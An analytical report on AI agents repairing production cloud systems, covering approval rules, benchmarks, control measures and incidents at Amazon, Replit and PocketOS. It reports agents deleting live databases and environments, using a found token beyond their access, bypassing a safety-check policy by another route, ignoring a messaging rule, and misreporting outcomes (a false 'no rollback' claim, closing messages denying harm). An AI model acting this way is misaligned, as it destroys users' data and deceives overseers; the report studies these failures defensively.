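Google lets an agent make some changes to production without an engineer's approval. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Operator, an agent that responds first when an alert fires. An engineer must approve its proposed fix for critical operations, but it repairs minor incidents alone. It has worked on thousands of incidents, but Google doesn't report what share of the agent's changes were wrong.

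AI Operator can't run commands on the infrastructure directly. It sends each proposed change to a gateway called Actus, which simulates the change, confirms that it addresses an open incident and checks for other actions that might conflict with it. If the risk seems too high, Actus requires an engineer's approval for that request. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress or revoke unattended operation across the company.

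At Google, a risky request from an agent automatically becomes a request for human approval, whereas Microsoft's agents can't start a multi-party approval. Google also requires agents to have identities separate from any person's and grants them access only when needed. AI Operator can work when nobody is signed in, so Google avoids Microsoft's after-hours problem. But the log entry for an unattended repair leads to an agent, so Google has to decide separately which person answers for the repair.

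An agent at Google begins by proposing fixes for people to approve. It gains autonomy only for specific kinds of incident, after its answers in tests have matched those of human experts often enough to be statistically convincing. These tests are a sensible basis for trusting an agent with routine faults, but they provide little evidence about faults outside the test set, which is presumably why AI Operator hands unfamiliar cases to engineers.

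An earlier Google account, *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026), was more cautious. It describes a simulated outage in which the agent proposes a restart and the engineer on call authorises it. The restart fails because the real cause is a bad configuration, and the agent then drafts a correction for people to review. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas call the agent a copilot and keep a person in the loop "at the moment", but expect that to change as confidence grows. AI Operator already handles minor incidents without a person in the loop.

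Google hasn't given customers a say in which level of autonomy applies. In *AI in SRE*, a shorter article with the same title as the white paper, Malesevic and Heiser write that agents must meet the same security, safety and privacy requirements as people and comply with the policies behind Google's promises to customers. Those promises concern the service, so Google can keep them using engineers, agents or both.

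Microsoft also uses Azure SRE Agent on its own services. By Microsoft's count, the agent had mitigated 35,000 incidents by March 2026. By August, according to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), it had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across over 3,000 internal services and resolved "up to 50%" without human intervention. Half of 1.5 million is more than twenty times the March figure, so either use grew enormously in five months or "resolved" covers much more than "mitigated", such as closing alerts that needed no repair. The August figures don't include how many incidents involved a change to a running system, or which run modes the teams had chosen.

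AWS has disclosed less about agents on its shared platform. It has published results from Amazon Ads, where nine teams use its operations agent to investigate faults. AWS reports that 86 per cent of tickets received an automated analysis of the cause and that investigations took 58 per cent less time. But Amazon Ads is in effect a customer of AWS, and finding a cause doesn't require permission to change anything. After an incident involving its coding agent Kiro, Amazon also made peer review mandatory for production access but didn't specify who counts as a peer, as The Stack pointed out.

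### What say customers have

Customers agree in advance to let the provider maintain its platform. Clause 1.6 of the AWS service terms published in May 2026 allows AWS to apply "upgrades, patches, bug fixes, or other maintenance" to its services. AWS promises only "reasonable efforts" to give notice of scheduled maintenance and makes no such promise for emergencies. Customers must also make reasonable efforts to comply with any maintenance requirements AWS notifies them about. Sinnet, which runs AWS's Beijing region, has almost the same clause.

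The clause doesn't distinguish between maintenance by a person and by an agent. If an agent repaired a failing switch, AWS could reasonably treat the work as an emergency and tell nobody beforehand. Even for a planned change, AWS would only have to try to give notice, and the notice wouldn't have to mention that an agent was doing the work.

Other duties to give notice don't fill this gap. Under its customer agreement, AWS must give customers 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that they use, with exceptions for emergencies, legal compliance and intellectual property disputes. It must also give 90 days' notice before it weakens a service level agreement (its published commitment on matters such as availability). Replacing the engineers who maintain a service with agents triggers neither duty if the service itself stays the same. AWS could therefore move an agent from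 proposing repairs to making them without having to notify customers under either clause.

Customers get more say when the provider works inside the customers' own accounts. Under AWS Managed Services, for example, AWS staff run a customer's systems, and AWS may request a maintenance window with 48 hours' notice. This is practical because the work affects only one customer. If each customer could veto changes to a shared switch, one of them could block a security patch that everyone else needed, so it makes sense for the provider to keep the final decision.

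That argument doesn't justify keeping the rules private. A provider could publish which kinds of change its agents make unattended, and who can stop them, without giving any customer a veto. Microsoft's study and Google's white paper describe some of this, but the companies can stop updating them whenever they like. Some regulated customers can negotiate or rely on audit rights, which an ordinary online shop is unlikely to have.

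The shop may not find out afterwards either. Google offers customers Access Transparency, a log of its staff's access to their content. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the log omits access by Google's standard automated systems and access that doesn't target customer data. A repair to a shared switch wouldn't target the shop's data, so the log probably wouldn't include it, even if the repair took the checkout down.

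## When should a person have to approve a change, and does approval work?

A person should have to approve an agent's change when the mistakes they would catch are more harmful than the delay. The shop can usually let its agent restart the checkout at 3 a.m. without asking anyone, but it should require approval before the agent deletes the environment and rebuilds it. Approval may not prevent much harm, though, because people often agree to requests they should refuse.

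### The criteria in use

Operators usually consider whether they could undo the change, how much it could damage (its blast radius), how urgent the repair is, whether anyone has seen the fault before and how sure they are of the diagnosis. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) sorts permitted repairs mainly by reversibility. It classes actions as low-risk if there is a well-tested way to undo them, and changes such as reorganising a database or permanently editing a configuration as high-risk because they have long-lasting side effects.

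Judging changes by reversibility alone gives odd results for the checkout. Payments dropped during a restart can't be recovered, but the loss is small. Enlarging the service is easy to undo, but the bill for the extra hours can be large. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of coding agents' failures, counts 48 incidents of direct financial loss, mostly because agents set up more computing resources than the job needed.

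The damage a change can do depends on its target as well as the action. Mehta (2026), in *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, argues that no policy can classify a change from the command alone. Mehta, whose team at Microsoft builds Azure SRE Agent, wants approval to depend on the combination of the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The same shutdown command is routine when a disposable test machine has stopped responding, but could be disastrous if used on a production server because a health check failed to run.

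A fault keeps doing damage while the agent waits for a person's approval, so urgency is a reason to act without asking. Asking makes more sense when the fault is unfamiliar or the diagnosis is uncertain, because the agent is more likely to be wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests setting a rule for each type of action rather than one rule for a whole session. The agent would take low-risk actions without asking, need approval for risky ones, and be barred from some others.

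### A rule for deciding

These criteria fit into one comparison. Require approval when:

agent's error rate × share of errors the approver catches × cost of an error > cost of waiting + cost of the approver's time

The left side is the average loss that approval prevents. Reversibility and blast radius determine the loss from an error, and urgency determines the loss from waiting. Novelty and confidence in the diagnosis affect the error rate.

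The figures here are illustrative. Suppose the shop loses $100 for each minute the checkout is down, and it takes 15 minutes to wake the duty manager and get an answer. Waiting costs $1,500, and her time adds perhaps $50. She catches 60 per cent of the agent's errors. For a restart, the agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a mistake costs $2,000, so approval saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $60. For a deletion, the agent is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, but a mistake destroys order records worth $2 million, so approval saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $2,000,000 = $24,000.

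| Illustrative case | Error rate | Share caught | Cost of an error | Approval saves | Asking costs | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 5% | 60% | $2,000 | $60 | $1,550 | No |
| Deletion | 2% | 60% | $2,000,000 | $24,000 | $1,550 | Yes |
| Deletion, inattentive approver | 2% | 5% | $2,000,000 | $2,000 | $1,550 | Yes, just |

A better approver wouldn't change the answer for the restart. Even if she caught every error, she would save only $100. Ignoring the cost of her time, she would have to reply within 36 seconds for the $60 to cover the downtime. For the deletion, approval would still be worthwhile after a wait of about four hours, which is long enough to find someone who knows the database.

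In the last row, approval is worth the delay even though the approver catches only 5 per cent of errors. The errors she misses still cost the shop an average of $38,000 for each deletion the agent proposes. The rule only compares asking for approval with not asking, so a "yes" doesn't mean that an approved deletion is safe.

### What the rule leaves out

Approvers also turn down good fixes. Suppose the manager refuses one good restart in ten, and each refusal adds 15 minutes of downtime. These refusals cost 0.95 × 0.1 × $1,500, or about $140 per request, which is more than twice what she saves by catching bad restarts.

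The rule also overstates the cost of waiting by treating it as fixed. Waiting costs money only if the fix would have worked. If the agent has misdiagnosed the fault, the checkout will stay down whether the agent restarts the service now or in 15 minutes. Waiting therefore costs less on average when the agent is less reliable, so the case for asking is stronger than the simple formula suggests.

Correlated errors are harder to quantify. The formula assumes that the approver is equally likely to catch any of the agent's errors. But if she relies on the agent's summary, she will tend to miss the errors that the agent explains convincingly, and those may be the expensive ones. An agent that misreads a faulty metric may also propose the same bad change to forty services in one night, and an approver who accepted the first proposal will probably accept the rest.

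An average is also a poor guide for a shop that would close after a $2 million loss. Such a shop might sensibly require approval for some changes that fail the test.

### How often agents get repairs wrong

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 faults in live systems. The systems ran on Kubernetes, software that manages applications across a group of servers, and handled simulated user traffic. The researchers introduced a real defect into each one, such as a wrong port number or a failing disk. The agent could read logs and run commands, and had to submit a diagnosis and then a repair. A language model marked the diagnosis against a checklist, while code checked whether the defect had gone and the system had recovered. Each agent tried each problem three times in a quiet system and three times with "noise", brief disturbances unrelated to the fault.

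Stratus, an agent designed for this work, repaired the most faults. It repaired 78.5 per cent when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a system without noise, and 40.4 per cent with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5. Claude Code, a coding agent, most often got both the diagnosis and the repair right, in 60.7 per cent of runs without noise and 53.7 per cent with noise. Developers have since released several stronger models, so today's agents probably do better.

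The results support treating an unfamiliar kind of problem as a reason to ask for approval. Stratus with Sonnet got both parts right in 63.7 per cent of quiet runs on problems that Clark and colleagues took from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. On 13 problems of kinds that only SREGym includes, it did so in 17.9 per cent. When a disk was returning errors, Stratus and Claude Code diagnosed a fault in the application's code in every run and never examined the disk.

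An unfamiliar fault can change whether the agent should ask before restarting the checkout. On the new kinds of failure with noise, OpenAI's coding agent Codex repaired 28 per cent, though Claude Code repaired 77 per cent. Suppose the shop's agent does as badly as Codex when it restarts the checkout to cure an unfamiliar fault. Approval now saves 0.72 × 0.6 × $2,000 = $864. Waiting costs only 0.28 × $1,500 = $420, because the other restarts wouldn't have helped. Even with $50 for the manager's time, the agent should ask. The same restart can therefore need approval for one fault and not for another, but a run mode that covers every incident applies the same rule to both.

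Repairs succeeded more often after a correct diagnosis, but agents sometimes fixed faults they had misdiagnosed. Across the agents and models, repairs succeeded 68 to 89 per cent of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22 to 62 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy without understanding the cause. Others kept trying; in quiet systems, Stratus with Sonnet averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one.

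SREGym's repair score depends on the system's final state, so an agent that makes two bad changes before a good one still passes. In production, all three changes would affect customers. ITBench's test is weaker, and Clark and colleagues note that an agent could pass 8 of its 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting components, which clears the alert but doesn't fix the defect.

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark made with IBM, tests only diagnosis. The agent examines recorded data from 59 Kubernetes incidents and lists the components that caused each one. It scores zero if it misses any cause. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so listing one wrong component alongside one correct one scores 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47 per cent in May 2026. By late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*,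 GPT-5.6 Sol had the top score at 56.2 per cent. An engineer reading the diagnosis could probably cope with one or two wrong components, but an agent that restarts everything on its list would also interrupt healthy services.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) measured harm, which neither benchmark does, by rebuilding 96 reported incidents offline. Each rebuild contained the hazard the original report blamed, such as a test program that wipes what turns out to be the live database. Nearly all had a matching version without the hazard. Five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1 per cent of sessions without it.

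The 18 and 33 per cent figures don't measure an agent's ordinary error rate, because every session contained a trap that had already caught an agent. Only two of the 199 incidents eligible for the study came from agents whose main job was cloud operations. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75 per cent of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2 per cent. An organisation would therefore learn more about its own risk by looking for shared databases and misleading names in its systems than by comparing vendors' scores.

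The illustrative figures may also understate the risk of deletions. When Yang and colleagues tested prototypes in 2025, the agents failed more often on updates that destroyed and recreated a machine than on live updates. The prototypes used much weaker models, but replacing a machine still requires the extra steps that caused those failures, such as saving a copy of the old machine.

### How often approvers notice

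A customer can't use how often an approver says yes to estimate what share of an agent's errors she catches. If the agent is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a perfect approver accepts 95 per cent of its requests. A manager who refuses one request in twenty at random also accepts 95 per cent, but she catches only 5 per cent of the errors. To tell the two apart, the customer would have to check the requests they refused, or mix some deliberately bad proposals with the real ones.

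Most evidence about real approvers comes from people using coding agents on their own files and projects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt hadn't included enough information, typically because it showed a command but not the command's effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

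Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough checking, can have causes other than laziness. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said their scrutiny depended on how much they trusted the agent, how important the task was, how much time they had and what the action might do. When payments are failing at 3 a.m., the stakes are a reason to check more carefully, but there is less time to do it. The paper also cites earlier research on security warnings, in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it.

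They also describe an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some decided whether to approve each action, some had a model review the actions, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. Yan counted the actions that got through despite going beyond what the agent was supposed to do. People had explicitly approved most of them. But the policies written in advance blocked fewer such actions than either kind of action-by-action review, so an operator can't assume that replacing tired approvers with rules will block more of them.

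The findings cast doubt on Microsoft's advice to stop asking people about fixes they always approve. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a settled preference, because people may be approving out of fatigue. An organisation that follows Microsoft's advice should check whether the approved restarts worked before it switches the agent to Autonomous.

An attentive approver can still fail if she sees only what the agent saw. Wang and colleagues had a model read the transcripts of 164 harmful sessions. The agent never named the hazard before acting, so its explanation would have given an approver no warning. In 64 sessions, the hazard appeared in something the agent had read, such as a file listing, so a person who read all the same material could have found it in at most 39 per cent of cases. To do better, she would need to know something about the system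 that the agent didn't, which is a good reason to choose an approver who has worked on the database over one who merely outranks the engineer.

Approval can prevent harm when the approver is ideal, but it can also leave more work unfinished. Wang and colleagues also tried a simulated user who approved only actions that the task called for, and the five models then caused no harm in 135 sessions. However, one of them, GPT-5.6-luna, finished only 7 of 27 tasks (26%), compared with 94 of 234 (40%) with no defence. The simulated user never got tired or rushed, so the experiment shows the most that approval could achieve.

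A steady rate of reversions wouldn't prove that reviewers were coping with more work. If a firm's developers used agents to submit twice as many pull requests and the firm later reverted the same share, quality per change would appear unchanged, but the firm would be reverting twice as many changes. Reversions also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and could undo. And a pull request can usually wait until a reviewer has time to read it, unlike a request to restart the checkout.

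Better prompts might raise the catch rate. Wang and colleagues tested warnings on agents in situations where the models had caused harm in 85 to 98 per cent of sessions. When the warning stated only the hazard, the models still caused harm in 58 to 82 per cent of sessions. When it also stated the consequence, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62 per cent for the other models. People may respond differently, but a manager is surely more likely to stop and think about "this removes the only copy of today's orders" than about the name of an environment.

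### Restricting the environment instead of asking

Mehta thinks adding approvals is the wrong way to make agents safer. If every meaningful change needs approval, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time". He thinks operators should instead limit what the agent can reach, so that it can do more by itself without doing much damage.

An approval requirement works only on the routes that people thought to cover. Mehta's team learned not to rely on instructions to agents. In one case, an agent was supposed to complete five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent relied on its memory of an earlier safe shutdown and went ahead by a route that the approval policy didn't cover.

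Microsoft has since moved its controls out of the agent's reach. Code that the agent writes runs in its own small virtual machine, which can connect only to permitted destinations. Real credentials stay outside that machine. A tool that needs one gets a stand-in, valid for one request to one destination, which a proxy outside the machine exchanges for the real credential. The agent can still attempt a forbidden request, but the request will fail.

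Experiments suggest that limits of this kind prevent a lot of harm without needing anyone's attention. With checks on the tools, such as spending caps, lists of permitted actions and narrower credentials, the five models that Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions. When the researchers disguised the harmful action to get past the check, the models caused harm in 98 of 352 sessions. Checks that look for a particular command are easy to evade, sometimes by accident, because an agent can often reach the same result in several ways.

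Environment restrictions also cannot stop a bad change that they permit. The agent that shut down the virtual machine was authorised to do so. For such cases, Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores each proposed change by its operation, target and evidence, and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Mehta describes this as the least settled part of the design. He also keeps human review for irreversible changes with serious consequences, so he disagrees with those who favour approvals mostly about changes that are reversible or less serious.

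Mehta writes that, for now, every change waits for human approval and deletions are blocked. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's documentation, in which incident response plans start in Autonomous mode. He may be describing how Microsoft runs the agent on its own systems.

The shop can apply the same idea more simply by making a backup before every deletion and testing that the backup can be restored. Suppose this cuts the cost of a wrong deletion from $2 million to $20,000. Approval then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $240, less than the cost of waiting. The backup reduces losses more than the manager's approval could, as long as the agent can't delete the backup too. *From Delegation to Action Approval* similarly suggests checkpoints for coding agents, so that developers can undo mistakes they failed to spot beforehand.

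### Should an agent be the first responder?

Tane (2026) argues in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* that agents should respond to every alert first. Companies set their alarms to go off rarely, he says, because each one may wake an engineer. An agent could follow up thousands of weak signals, such as a 3 per cent slowdown, without taking up an engineer's time, and before any of them turned into an outage. It would page a person only when it couldn't work something out, and would hand over the evidence it had collected. Tane is building a company around this idea.

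He gives people a larger role than the title suggests. He would let some fixes run automatically, but he wants investigations to end in a pull request, with the agent's evidence attached, for an engineer to accept or reject. He recommends that a team start by giving an agent read access, pointing it at one noisy alert and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

Anthropic works in roughly this way when its system for testing and releasing software breaks. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes an engineer who hears at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests have stopped running and asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the tests disappeared when someone switched on a feature that morning, which saves the engineer what might have been an hour of searching.

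Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, accepts that agents will fix many problems, but worries about the ones they can't. A controller that handles more kinds of trouble has to be more complex, which makes it harder for people to predict. He expects that agents will one day try to repair a fault they can't fix and make it worse. Engineers will join late and have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents have done since, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein doubts that better models will help, since he expects their behaviour to become harder to reason about.

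Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can tell when a problem is beyond its ability. Tane's plan depends on the agent paging someone at the right moment. The evidence from Clark and colleagues favours Hochstein. Their agents settled on the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases found evidence of the real cause but set it aside because it didn't fit. None of the agents that misread the disk fault behaved as though they had met something new. Clark and colleagues used simulated faults and older models, and Hochstein's worst case remains a prediction. But an operator shouldn't rely on the agent to decide when to call for help.

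A limit on attempts would meet much of his concern. The shop could let its agent investigate first and restart the checkout once for a memory shortage it has seen before. If that fails, the agent stops making changes and wakes the engineer. Under the approval rule, a change that didn't need approval before the failed restart may well need it minutes later, because the failure is evidence that the diagnosis was wrong. Another unaided attempt is then more likely to be a mistake, and less is lost by waiting because the next fix probably won't work either.

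### Stopping an agent partway

Engineers need a way to stop an agent that is making things worse, and telling it to stop may not be enough. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave agents a rule against messaging other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents that lacked a decryption key still posted on a shared message board.

It helps if a model accepts shutdown, but an operator can't rely on that in an emergency. Cutting off the agent's permissions or its connection to the cloud platform is safer, because neither requires the model to cooperate. Mehta suggests asking whether an agent can inspect, change or bypass the machinery that supplies its tools and credentials. Operators should also ask whether the agent can do any of these things to its stop button.

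Stopping can also do damage. If the manager halts a rebuild after the agent has deleted the old environment but before the new one works, the shop has no checkout. Operators should therefore decide beforehand where a long change can safely pause, such as after the backup and before the deletion. AWS's newer staged plans allow for this. A restart, by contrast, may finish before anyone can stop it. The right to stop is most valuable when an agent makes many changes in a row, and it can't replace approval for a single drastic change.

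It also works only if someone is watching the right things. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its closing message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, so the manager should watch the checkout itself and not just the agent's account of it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers who watch an agent and expect to interrupt it may review its requests less closely. If so, a shop that adds a stop button could lose some of the protection it had from approval.

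When several agents are involved, each may leave the checking to another. This could happen where one agent diagnoses a fault and another writes the fix, as in AWS's pipeline from its operations agent to Kiro. A company with such a pipeline could make one agent responsible for checking the target and the backup before any change runs. It should also name the person on duty who can stop all the agents, because two managers might each assume that the other is watching.

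## Who was held responsible when AI agents damaged production systems?

Companies mostly blamed whoever had given the agent too much access, but they rarely agreed on who that was. Amazon blamed user error, citing misconfigured access controls. Replit, which makes a coding agent, accepted that its product had failed. The founder of PocketOS, a small software company, blamed two of his suppliers, and a developer who lost his website's database blamed himself. All these cases involved coding agents, not the specialised operations agents that Microsoft and AWS sell.

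### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

The *Financial Times* based its account on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to a summary of the report by the technology news site GeekWire, AWS engineers let Kiro change a system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The online shop would have required an emergency board's consent for the same kind of repair.

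The newspaper's sources said AWS treated AI tools such as Kiro as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. A senior AWS employee said there had been at least two such outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

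Amazon replied on 20 February 2026, blaming the interruption on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of its 39 regions. It added that no customer had asked about the interruption and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

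These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted or describe what Kiro had done. It acknowledged that engineers were using AI tools but called this a coincidence.

Amazon and the employees who spoke to the *Financial Times* contradict each other most plainly about a second outage. The employees said it involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial covers only AWS.

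Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and the peer review rule for production access. According to The Decoder, these safeguards fit poorly with the claim of user error. That criticism seems unfair, because even a company that blamed the engineer entirely would want a colleague to check the next change. But the new rule suggests that AWS had left a gap in its approvals that one engineer could not have been expected to close.

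Amazon's leaders had also encouraged the use of Kiro, setting a goal of 80 per cent weekly use and tracking adoption, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. An engineer who used it in December was therefore doing what management wanted.

### Can it be both user error and AI error?

Amazon's phrase was "user error, not AI error", as if one ruled out the other. Assigning the six decision rights shows that both could have contributed:

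| Right | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits | AWS, through the engineer's role and its rules on review | The role allowed too much, and the rules let the engineer proceed without a second approval |
| Propose | Kiro | It chose to delete and recreate the environment, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Approve | The engineer, alone | The engineer either approved the deletion or let Kiro act without asking; the public accounts don't settle which |
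| Execute | Kiro, with the engineer's permissions | It carried out the deletion |
| Stop | Presumably the engineer | Nobody has said publicly whether anyone tried |
| Reverse | Presumably AWS's engineers | The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to the *Financial Times* |

If the newspaper's account is right, the outage required at least two mistakes, including a role broad enough to allow the deletion and a proposal for such a destructive repair. Avoiding either one would have prevented the outage that day. Amazon's explanation is about the role's permissions and the newspaper's is about the proposed repair, so both can be true.

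Amazon reasonably argues that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, which is a good reason to fix the role first. But this doesn't show that the deletion was equally likely without AI. An engineer who knew the system might never have considered deleting it, and a script would have done so only if somebody had written that step.

Amazon blamed a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software, Engadget reports, although people presumably wrote and deployed that software.

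"User error" might still be a sensible answer to a different question, which is who should answer for the outage. Software can't. But here the user was an Amazon engineer running Amazon's tool on Amazon's system. Amazon was the provider, the vendor and the operator, so the phrase only moves blame around inside the company. It would matter much more to a customer who bought Kiro and lost an environment in the same way, because "user error" would then mean the customer's error. (Whether the customer could recover anything would depend on the contract.)

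The approval row matters most for judging the engineer, because reading "delete the environment" and agreeing to it is a different mistake from turning the prompts off. Amazon's internal post-mortem probably records which of these happened.

### Amazon's retail outages, March 2026

Within three weeks of its reply about Kiro, Amazon was in another dispute about AI and outages, this time on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. In the longest one it describes, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours.

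NDTV summarises internal documents that *Business Insider* obtained about two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. The documents listed Amazon's AI assistant Q as one of the triggers. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without following the formal documentation and approval process.

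An early version of a document for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting, according to the *Financial Times*, which saw both versions.

Amazon said only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far.

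This explanation is hard to accept as stated, because Amazon itself says that the AI tool proposed something wrong and an engineer carried it out. The weak limits explain why the damage spread, but not why the engineer made the mistake.

The incident also shows that a read-only agent can contribute to damage even if it only gives advice. If the wiki incident was the outage of 2 March, which seems likely, an AI tool's advice contributed to 120,000 lost orders. No permission check would have prevented that, because the engineer was presumably allowed to make the change.

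Reports also differ on whether Amazon introduced a new sign-off rule. In *‘Proceed with caution’*, Rogelberg (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, planned to make junior and mid-level engineers get sign-off from more senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied that such a requirement existed.

But *Business Insider*'s documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to record each change in an approval tool, pass automated checks and get two people to review the change. Treadwell called this "controlled friction".

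Both statements can be true if the reset covered every change to those systems, made with or without AI. That would also be the better rule, because the 5 March outage led to more than fifty times as many lost orders as the one on 2 March. According to the documents, the cause of the 5 March outage was a skipped approval, not AI.

Two reviewers help only if they read the change. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer said that colleagues relied on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

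### Replit, July 2025

When the customer is a separate company or an individual, blame can no longer stay inside one firm. Replit runs a platform where people build apps by instructing an AI agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a press article saying that Jason Lemkin, a software investor, built an app there using Replit's agent and database. Replit was therefore both the vendor and the host.

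Replit's product gave the agent access to the live database while the app was still in development. Lemkin had called a code freeze, an instruction to stop making changes, but the permissions didn't enforce it. The agent deleted the database, which, according to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. This was wrong, and he recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). LatestLY reproduces his post saying that the rollback had worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the records for good. Whoever holds the right to reverse a change should check the backups directly instead of asking the agent that made it.

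Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". He didn't blame Lemkin, and NDTV reports that he promised a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing anything.

Amazon's argument would have sounded odd coming from Masad, even though a person could also have deleted an unprotected live database. His company's customers often can't configure database permissions themselves, and a vendor that sells to beginners has to set most of the limits for them.

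### A developer who blamed himself

In early 2026, engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website. According to Nolan, a small setup mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify which resources were live. The automation was supposed to remove duplicates, but it destroyed the site's network, services and database, including years of course data.

AWS support helped Grigorev restore the data. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and that letting it both make and execute the changes had removed the checks that should have stopped the deletion. Anthropic hadn't commented when Nolan's article appeared.

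Claude Code already let users require permission before particular actions, so Grigorev's self-criticism is fair. His situation resembles Amazon's account of its own engineer's. The case for blaming a user is strongest when a safer option was available and easy to find. In the PocketOS case, the customer and the host disagreed about whether there was such an option.

### PocketOS, Cursor and Railway, April 2026

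Four companies were involved in this deletion. PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, used a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

PocketOS had not meant to give the agent access to production. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was working in staging, a testing environment, when it had a problem with a credential. It searched for an API token (a string that works like a password for programs) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete storage.

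The agent used the token to delete a storage volume that held the production database, apparently assuming that this would affect only staging. Railway's platform accepted the token and deleted the volume at once. The whole operation took nine seconds.

The volume-level backups were also deleted, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails.

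Crane blamed Cursor for advertising safeguards that hadn't worked. He blamed Railway for deleting a volume without asking for confirmation, storing backups in the same volume as the data and issuing tokens with unlimited permissions. He contacted lawyers and put off deciding whether Anthropic was also responsible. He said less about PocketOS's part, although it had left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere.

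Railway disputed part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works at Railway, listed narrower tokens that cover one workspace or one project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave a token more access than it needed.

So a safer option existed, but Crane could easily have missed it. The narrower tokens also wouldn't have fully resolved his complaint, because they limit where a token works, and he wanted one that could only change domains. As Abdelwahab describes it, only Railway's sign-in system for outside apps offers permissions that detailed.

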